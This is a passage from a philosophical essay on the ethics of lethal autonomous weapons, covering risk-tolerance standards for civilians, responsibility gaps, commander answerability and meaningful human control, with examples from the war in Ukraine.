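The remaining question is whether morality permits any such failures. If it demanded perfect reliability, which Simpson and Müller call a strict tolerance level, someone would be to blame for every civilian a robot killed. The case for strictness, which they present first, is that robots expose enemy civilians to a new risk that they never agreed to and seem to gain nothing from, while the soldiers who would otherwise have fought stay safe. It is like a world out of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only Toads have cars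 and the other animals have to walk.

Simpson and Müller make the objection precise with an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death. Lenman compared two policies, E and F, and they added two more, G and H.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
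| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F causes nine fewer deaths than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe than they were to make the rest safer. Lenman holds that those who impose a risk must take all reasonable precautions and be able to justify them to each person affected, a standard F fails because no one could justify it to that million.

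Policy G is different because everyone is better off than under E. Half the people escape the risk completely, and the other half face half their former risk. Policy H would be fairer still, and anyone who could choose it should. But an army with robots cannot offer anything like H, since it takes its own soldiers out of danger altogether and cannot do the same for civilians near the fighting.

Simpson and Müller argue that robots could be like G. They say we should compare the civilians' risk with what they would face from a human army, not with their risk in peacetime. When a council builds a dam above a valley that often floods, the villagers face a new danger, because the dam might burst. They are still better off if it is less likely to drown them than the floods were. Refusing such an improvement because other people gain more would be an extreme form of egalitarianism.

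They conclude that the use of killer robots has to meet two conditions:

1. Enemy civilians must face less risk of unjust death than they would from an all-human force.
2. That risk must be as low as technology allows.

Simpson and Müller expected some robots to pass, most obviously in the air, under water, in space and in nearly uninhabited areas. They also thought that within ten years robots might patrol the border of eastern Ukraine and attack only Russian armour and artillery. They argued that governments should set the tolerance level and license robots only after thorough testing. Their slogan, "Regulate; don't ban", still has supporters. *Warfare* (2026), for example, favours reasonable limits on use over preemptive bans.

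Simpson and Müller do not claim to have shown that using killer robots is right all things considered. Such weapons might make war too likely, let governments fight without public consent, deprive soldiers of the chance to stop an unjust war by refusing to fight, and do widespread psychological harm. In a footnote, they allow that the law could be stricter than morality and make someone liable for every malfunction, because this might save lives. Their view is therefore compatible with Crootof's war torts.

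### Less risk than what?

Their first condition treats civilians as one group, but the argument for it supports a stricter condition. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, points out that in many places men carry weapons as a matter of honour without being combatants. Suppose robots halved civilian deaths overall but killed more of these men than human soldiers would. For these men, this would be policy F. If an army must be able to justify the risk to each person, robots must not put any such group at greater risk than human soldiers would.

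It also has to include soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, the people Sparrow was originally concerned with. Sparrow thinks recognising them may be the hardest task for a robot even where there are no civilians, since a wounded man on the ground can look like one lying in ambush. The problem is no longer remote. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* quotes a captured Russian soldier who saw no Ukrainian soldiers on the battlefield, only drones, until he surrendered.

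The comparison with the dam fails in one respect, because a dam does not make rain more likely. If robots make war more likely, civilians can be worse off even when each war is less dangerous. Suppose the chance of war is 10 per cent and a civilian's risk of unjust death in it is 4 in 1,000, so the overall risk is 4 in 10,000. If robots halve the risk in war but double the chance of war, the overall risk stays the same, yet the robots pass the test.

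Müller replies that every weapon that strikes from a distance has this effect, that remotely piloted drones already have it, and that it fades once the other side has the weapon too. He accepts that war may become more likely in the short run, and that the overall result depends on how much less bad wars become. His point about drones is a good one, but if an army can already keep its soldiers safe with piloted drones, the alternative to robots is those drones, not an all-human force. And if a drone with a human operator would kill fewer civilians than an autonomous one, the requirement of the lowest feasible risk rules out the autonomous one.

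Sparrow objects to judging robots by any human baseline. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants is not excused because other soldiers kill three. This objection works against Arkin, but less well against Simpson and Müller, whose second condition already forbids negligence. The remaining errors are ones that no one could reasonably have prevented, and human soldiers make those too. Sparrow also denies that civilians' preference for robots would amount to consent, since the attacker is in effect telling them to accept the robots or face its troops. He is right about consent, but civilians don't consent to any other form of attack either, and if the war is going to happen they still have a reason to want the safer weapon.

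### Evidence from the war in Ukraine

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports what Ukrainian investigators found. The drone flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals, and drones of this kind had no antenna through which an operator could control them. Its code showed what kinds of target its makers had trained it to attack. Someone had programmed it to fly to the petrol station and then pick the final target itself, probably a propane tank. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get around a building and exploded nearby. An analyst at CSIS, a Washington think tank, called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian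 autonomous drone.

By Simpson and Müller's standards, someone is to blame for this accident. Buildings are an ordinary condition in a city, so a weapon for use there has to cope with them. Someone also chose to send a drone to blow up propane tanks where civilians buy petrol, which would have endangered them even if the drone had worked perfectly. The investigators could read the code because it was unencrypted, which gives some support to Müller's hopes for digital records, but they could not identify who sent the drone just from knowing what it was built to attack.

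One strike cannot show that autonomous drones are more dangerous to civilians than piloted ones, any more than Andy's hallucinations show that mefloquine is unsafe. That would take a comparison of many strikes of both kinds under similar conditions. The reports from Ukraine contain no such comparison, and there may be too few autonomous strikes to make one. Meduza notes that until now armies have used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets an operator had already chosen. El País, in *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026), reports that the Red Cross vehemently opposes AI weapons without human involvement, while some experts consider them safer.

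The easy cases look much as Simpson and Müller expected. Ukraine has destroyed dozens of Russian drones with AI-driven systems, according to JL's *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (2026), a blog post about another New York Times report. A system that attacks only other drones does not have to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes a very different earlier test, in which ten Ukrainian quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Those instructions did nothing to protect civilians, so their safety depended on whoever chose the place, the person Himmelreich looked to for responsibility in 2019.

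Measuring the risk before anyone uses the weapon is harder still. A report reposted in the AI Incident Database calls Ukraine "a fast-feedback, live-fire test range", and Ukrainian officials told the New York Times that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. When an army tests its weapons on an inhabited city, civilians bear the risk that testing should have measured beforehand.

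Careful tests can also go out of date. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that no testing can anticipate everything such a system will do, and that its accuracy declines over time. Simpson and Müller foresaw that enemies would learn to use camouflage and human shields, but thought that robots would probably still pass. This seems too quick, because an enemy, unlike a flood that threatens a bridge, can adapt to the design. If the enemy disguises tanks as trucks, the robot's designers must make it either let some tanks through or attack more trucks. A licence would therefore have to lapse unless the regulator kept counting deaths after deployment, and in wartime most of the data would belong to the army that wants to keep the weapon.

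### Respect, and whether people will get used to it

Sparrow believes that even if robots met both conditions, it would still be wrong to send them to kill people, but by 2016 he based this on respect and no longer on responsibility. He starts from Thomas Nagel's 1972 argument that whatever we intentionally do to people, even in war, must be aimed at them as persons. A soldier who shoots an enemy has at least judged that this man is a combatant. When a robot picks the target, nobody seems to have decided whether that person should live or die.

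As Sparrow points out, this holds only if the robot does the killing. If the robot is a tool, the officer who launches it does the killing and need not know who the victims are, just as an officer who fires a cruise missile at a building 1,000 km away need not know. Sparrow admits that his responsibility argument probably depends on a "richer and more demanding" idea of autonomy than the one he now uses, which requires only that a weapon choose targets without oversight and be complex enough to leave some uncertainty about what it will attack. He thought some of the weapons then under development would have no agency at all. This concession means that his 2007 argument largely does not apply to such weapons.

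Sparrow's remaining argument depends on convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. What counts as mutilation depends partly on shared attitudes. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people. He infers that most people see such killing as deeply disrespectful, and he thinks this is enough to justify a treaty that bans the weapons as evil in themselves.

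Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, reply that robots do not differ in this regard from weapons that armies already accept. They add that if an army may send soldiers, and robots would kill fewer civilians, respect permits it to send the robots. Sparrow answers in *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016) that people who would use any weapon whenever the results were good do not really believe that some weapons are evil in themselves. But he grants in a note that only the most hardline would refuse to use such a weapon however many lives were at stake, and suggests that using one is "a moral tragedy even if it saves lives". This is a large concession, because an act can be tragic and still be right, so Jenkins and Purves could agree with him and still support sending the robots.

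The philosopher Jack Madock gives a more sweeping reply. He imagines a war in which autonomous weapons make it possible to fight without loss of life. He argues that such a war must be permissible, so objections based on responsibility or respect cannot be correct. But those objections are about killing people, which doesn't happen in the war he imagines.

Simpson and Müller concede that people may have a special horror of dying at the hands of a robot. If that horror were strong and lasting enough, it could justify a strict tolerance level, or giving up the weapons. But they expect it to fade as robots become part of ordinary life, and being killed by one to stop being an insult. Shoppers soon got used to self-checkout machines, and hardly anyone now thinks artillery more disrespectful than fighting face to face. Sparrow admits in a note that this could happen if the campaign for a ban fails,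 and that his argument would then no longer apply. He thinks it more likely that outrage will grow, because people want to preserve the distinction between "us" and "them".

Neither side has much evidence for its forecast. Even if Simpson and Müller are right that the public will get used to killer robots, the change would come too late for the people killed before then. Shoppers got used to self-checkouts by using them, and the people of Zaporizhzhia may become as familiar with autonomous drones, but that would hardly show that they accept being killed by one.

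## Himmelreich's reply of 2019 that commanders answer for the risk they take

Simpson and Müller accept that a robot may kill a civilian without anyone being to blame. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues that the commander who sent the robot can still be responsible, because the commander chose to take that risk. He counts people as responsible if they are answerable, whether or not they are blameworthy.

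Himmelreich knew of no precise definition of a responsibility gap, so he proposed one. A gap exists if and only if:

1. a "merely minimal agent" does something,
2. no one is responsible for it, and
3. a human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

Himmelreich assumes that autonomous weapons are merely minimal agents, which can form beliefs, decide and act but cannot be responsible for what they do. They are agents only in the thin sense in which a driverless car decides to stop at a light. The definition excludes floods and landslides but, as he points out, not animals, so a dog that bites someone could leave a responsibility gap too. The dog example makes him hesitate to call gaps bad in themselves, but he assumes for the sake of argument that gaps caused by weapons are bad.

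Himmelreich also grants that people are responsible only for what they control. Sparrow ruled out holding the commander responsible because an order does not determine what an autonomous weapon does. Himmelreich denies that this leaves the commander without control.

### What a commander controls

On Himmelreich's test, commanders control whether an outcome occurs if there is an order they can give such that:

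- if they give it, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations, and
- if they do not give it, the outcome does not occur in any of those situations.

This test is demanding, since an order that only makes an outcome more likely fails it. Himmelreich does not say which situations are relevantly similar. If those situations included every case of engine failure, commanders would control almost nothing.

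Himmelreich applies the test to two commands. In one, a commander orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time, and it does. It would have done so in similar situations too, and would not have done so without the order, so the commander controlled the bombing. In the other, the commander tells the weapon to patrol a large region and engage legitimate targets, with no communication during the mission. It finds one and bombs it. If things had been slightly different, it might have bombed something else or nothing, so the commander did not control whether it bombed this target. But the commander did control whether it might bomb some target, which Himmelreich calls a probabilistic outcome.

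As an invented example of such control, suppose a weapon has a 1 in 200 chance of hitting the wrong target in each attack, and makes 20 attacks whose errors are independent. The chance that it gets all of them right is 0.995²⁰, or about 90.5 per cent. By ordering the attacks, the commander therefore raises the chance of at least one wrongful attack from 0 to about 9.5 per cent. The commander cannot control which attack, if any, goes wrong, but could reduce the risk to about 4.9 per cent by limiting the weapon to 10 attacks.

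### Three claims that cannot all be true

An obvious objection is that the commander seems responsible for this bombing, and not just for a risk. Himmelreich replies that the following claims are inconsistent:

1. The commander does not control whether the weapon bombs these particular people.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for the bombing of these particular people.

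Rejecting any one of these premises blocks the responsibility gap argument, and each premise has opponents. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza defend a weaker notion of control, under which the commander does control this bombing.

On several other theories, responsibility does not require control. Believers in moral luck think people can be responsible for outcomes beyond their control. Susan Wolf and Angela Smith hold people responsible for what reflects their judgments and attitudes. Others trace responsibility back to an earlier choice, as when a drunk driver causes a crash. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a driver who knows he has epilepsy but takes the risk of driving, then loses control of the car during a seizure and injures a cyclist.

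Himmelreich gives up the claim that the commander is responsible for this particular bombing. He can then keep both the requirement of control and his strict test for it, so defenders of the gap can't object that he has relaxed the standard. But he has to explain why the claim seemed true. He thinks people are right that the commander is answerable or blameworthy, and that they are much less sure exactly what for.

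Himmelreich imagines a killer who has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer controls whether one of the two dies, but not which one. He is plainly responsible for the death, even though chance picked the victim. The example is not quite parallel to the commander's case, because the killer wants a death and is certain to get one, while the commander wants no wrongful deaths and may well cause none.

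Himmelreich's other example is closer to the commander's case. A climber will die without help, and the leader of a mountain rescue team orders an attempt that everyone knows is risky. The climber and one of the rangers die. The leader meant well and may deserve no blame, but still has to answer for the decision, and perhaps apologise. The climber needed the rescue, though, whereas surrendering soldiers gain nothing from the drone, so the commander has more to justify than the rescue leader, for the reasons of fairness that Simpson and Müller discuss.

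### Mistakes, massacres and foresight

In Himmelreich's main case, a drone bombs surrendering soldiers because it mistakes them for legitimate targets. In Sparrow's case, the aircraft knows the soldiers are surrendering and bombs them anyway. Himmelreich calls the first an error of belief and the second an error of intent. He thinks his reply covers both, because the commander took the risk that the weapon would attack the wrong people, whatever the reason.

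Some defenders of the gap object that the commander could not foresee the attack. Himmelreich answers that people in authority have to foresee more when the stakes are higher, and that anyone can foresee that a weapon will sometimes hit the wrong target. Armies also test their weapons and tell commanders how often the weapons fail. He could add Sparrow's concession, which he quotes in a note, that an officer who fires unpredictable artillery is responsible for where the shells land.

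He admits that this is not conclusive, and it is less convincing for errors of intent. Testers can count how often a weapon mistakes a truck for a tank, but a weapon that would massacre prisoners only in very unusual circumstances may never do so in a test. Even for ordinary mistakes, a commander may know that a weapon can fail without knowing how often. If the invented weapon errs once in 50 attacks in the region where it is sent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack in 20 is about 33 per cent, but a commander who relied on the test figure would put it at 9.5 per cent.

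### Is this more than being responsible for deployment?

Himmelreich describes the probabilistic outcome as one in which the army deploys the weapon and it either bombs some target or bombs none. This outcome occurs whenever the army deploys the weapon, so controlling it is the same as controlling deployment. Sparrow never denied that commanders control deployment, only that this control makes them responsible for the killing.

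Himmelreich would do better to define the outcome as the risk itself, such as a 9.5 per cent chance of a wrongful attack. This passes his test, since the risk exists if the commander gives the order and not otherwise. Creating this risk is also more than just deploying the weapon, because the same weapon over an empty sea would create almost no such risk. The commander must then justify how large the risk was, where the weapon flew and who was in danger.

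This makes control rather easy to have, however. People who have a child create a small chance that the child will one day murder someone, yet they do not have to answer for the murder. Himmelreich can reply that control is only part of what makes someone responsible. He leaves open how unlikely an outcome must be before a person no longer answers for it. The commander's role probably matters more than the odds, because commanders send weapons out to kill and have a duty to keep them from killing the wrong people.

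Himmelreich also says that negligent and reckless commanders are blameworthy, but leaves open when others are. If the risk was justified, the commander only has to answer for it. The families of the dead can then ask why the army used this weapon in this place, but they will not learn why it targeted their relatives if no one understands how it selects targets. If "responsible" means blameworthy, Sparrow's case is still a gap by Himmelreich's definition, because a pilot who knowingly bombed surrendering soldiers would be blameworthy.

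### Answering without being at fault

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener doubts that we need anyone to blame in such cases. *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024), his article in *Ethics*, discusses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who hits and kills a child although he has done nothing wrong. In *AI and Responsibility*, an article from the same year, Kiener holds that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. The driver meets both conditions, so he owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care, even if all he can say is that he did his best.

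Kiener's argument starts from an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If I promise to take my children to the beach and then cannot, my reason for taking them becomes a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. A driver who has killed a child by accident can no longer spare the child, and the next best thing includes answering to the parents. He would insult them if he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect his judgment.

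Himmelreich argues that commanders answer for the risk they take. On Kiener's view, they answer for the deaths themselves, because a person need only have helped to cause a harm, not controlled it, to answer for it. Kiener's view is closer to what the relatives of the dead want.

It also makes many people answerable. If two assassins shoot someone who would have survived either bullet alone, each must answer for the whole death. Likewise, the engineers, testers, regulators and users of an AI system may all have to answer for the harm it does, however small their contributions. Kiener concludes that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. But in practice no one can hold all these people answerable, and picking out a few would be arbitrary.

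One of Kiener's solutions is for someone suitable to volunteer, declaring that they take responsibility and so permitting others to hold them answerable. He develops the view in his book *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2025). The volunteer accepts only a duty to answer, which is easier to defend than Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check", which required the signatory to accept punishment for something they may not have done wrong. For weapons, picking out the commander seems less arbitrary than Kiener's dilemma suggests, because the commander chose when and where to use the weapon.

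Kiener challenges believers in the gap to explain why blame would still be needed once there is a fair practice of making people answer questions. Sparrow would reply that blame deters carelessness, since an officer who faces only questions has less reason to be careful than one who faces prison. But Kiener allows blame if the answers reveal a fault, so careless officers still have something to fear. He gives up blame only for careful officers, whom Sparrow himself thinks it is unfair to blame.

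### Would a gap do any harm?

Kiener names Peter Königs and John Danaher among philosophers who deny that responsibility gaps are a problem. The handbook chapter with the epileptic driver argues for a cautious version of this view. People hold one another responsible partly to prevent further wrongs, and an engineer may achieve that by repairing the machine, without anyone being punished. They also do it to affirm the victim's dignity, which the chapter suggests a funeral can do too. A funeral is hard to accept as a full substitute, because it honours a soldier killed by lightning just as well and does not express that anyone wronged the person who died.

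Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, questions Sparrow's principle that killing in war is permissible only if someone can be held responsible for it. On one view, whether a killing is permissible depends on whether the person killed was liable to attack, for example because they posed an unjust threat. A weapon could then permissibly kill such a person even if no one was responsible for the killing. But this view would not permit killing surrendering soldiers, who are not liable to attack. Leveringhaus points out that states can pay compensation for wrongful deaths. The United States compensated the victims of Robert Bales, a staff sergeant who left his base in Afghanistan without permission and shot civilians, but in that case it could also charge him with murder.

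### Who has to understand the weapon

Himmelreich's commander needs to know the risk, but the weapon itself can be as crude as a landmine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, ask more of the weapon. Campaigners and diplomats had been calling for "meaningful human control" without a detailed account of what it was. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but hardly in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions:

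- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and why others may hold them responsible for its effects.

They illustrate a failure of tracking with a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon that identified soldiers by an equally irrelevant feature might do well in tests and still not be under meaningful human control.

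A landmine also fails the tracking condition, because it does not respond to any reason for sparing a child. Yet whoever lays it controls the risk and, on Himmelreich's account, can be responsible for it. His account therefore helps identify someone who can answer for a weapon, but it doesn't show that the weapon is fit for use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions are meant as requirements for designers. They do not ensure that the commander understands the weapon, because the person who understands it may be an engineer far from the war. Khomkhunsorn, in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that there is no gap in blameworthiness, but that there are gaps in people's ability to explain what AI did and in their readiness to prevent harm.

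Armies already divide responsibility among many people. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that a weapon's creators and its military and civilian superiors can share responsibility for what it does, because the chain of command limits its autonomy and divides decisions between levels. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, gives the example of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl and killed her parents and sister. Before the crime, Green had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman blames Green's superiors for leaving him on duty, but does not consider Green any less guilty. He argues that commanders are likewise to blame if they give a weapon a task it cannot be trusted with.

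This reply works well when there are warnings, as there were many times with Green, but Sparrow's aircraft may give none. Green, unlike the aircraft, could also be punished, and he died in prison. Schieman responds to the worry that blaming commanders would be unfair with "so much the worse for fairness", which accepts one side of Sparrow's dilemma but does not remove the dilemma.

Schieman's practical advice is more helpful. The US Navy's Captor mine listened for Soviet submarines and fired a torpedo at them, but its users could limit the danger to other ships by choosing where and when to lay it. The navy's Aegis air-defence system can fire without human intervention, but crews generally reserve that mode for last-ditch defence, when there is little time to decide and an incoming missile is easier to recognise. In both cases, commanders reduce the risk in Himmelreich's sense without choosing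 each target.

*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) places responsibility below the commander, with a "handler" who answers for an AI system as a soldier answers for a combat dog. The soldier must allow for the dog's mistakes when deciding when to take off its muzzle, and the handler of an AI system must stop a strike that is too dangerous. But a handler may have little real power to refuse. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns that the operator can become a "moral crumple zone", the person who takes the blame for the whole organisation's failures because they were nearest to the machine. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone but had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and its crash than people who had one. Their feelings do not settle who was responsible, but they fit Himmelreich's view, which applies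 only to commanders who could have chosen not to deploy the weapon. If a handler had no such choice, the officer who gave the order should answer.

### What commanders know about the systems in use

That officer may know the weapon less well than the handler does. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that senior commanders might have only a generic understanding of what an AI system and the units receiving it can do when they decide to deploy it, while the units know which of their members understand the system best. Himmelreich's assumption that armies will tell commanders the failure rate therefore depends on the quality of the information that reaches them.

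Filler takes a stricter view in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter from May 2026. He argues that armies must not use a system they cannot reliably understand in the place where they mean to use it. An algorithm trained in cities may treat behaviour as hostile that is ordinary for civilians in the countryside. In such a case, Filler blames the person who relied on the system's certification. He regards any responsibility gap as the result of an institution's choices, and fears that AI will serve as a "moral car wash" for leaders who would rather not feel that they ordered a killing. His model is the captain of a US Navy ship, who can lose her command because of a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep.

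Himmelreich's problem about control hardly arises for the many AI systems that only recommend targets, because a person decides on each strike. That person's knowledge matters more, since approving a recommendation without understanding it is not much of a safeguard. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models on military decisions, says the division of responsibility between people and such systems is unresolved, and calls for clear legal duties for both operators and designers.

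There is little public evidence about what commanders knew in actual attacks. The handbook chapter cites a report in which UN experts on Libya wrote that Kargu-2 drones may have hunted down and attacked retreating soldiers without a data connection to their operators. If they did, the attack resembles Himmelreich's second command, in which communication ends after the order goes out. Anyone who tried to surrender would have depended on the drone to detect this, because no operator could have called it off. To judge whoever launched the drones, an investigator would need to know how often the drones misidentified people and whether anyone had told the commander.
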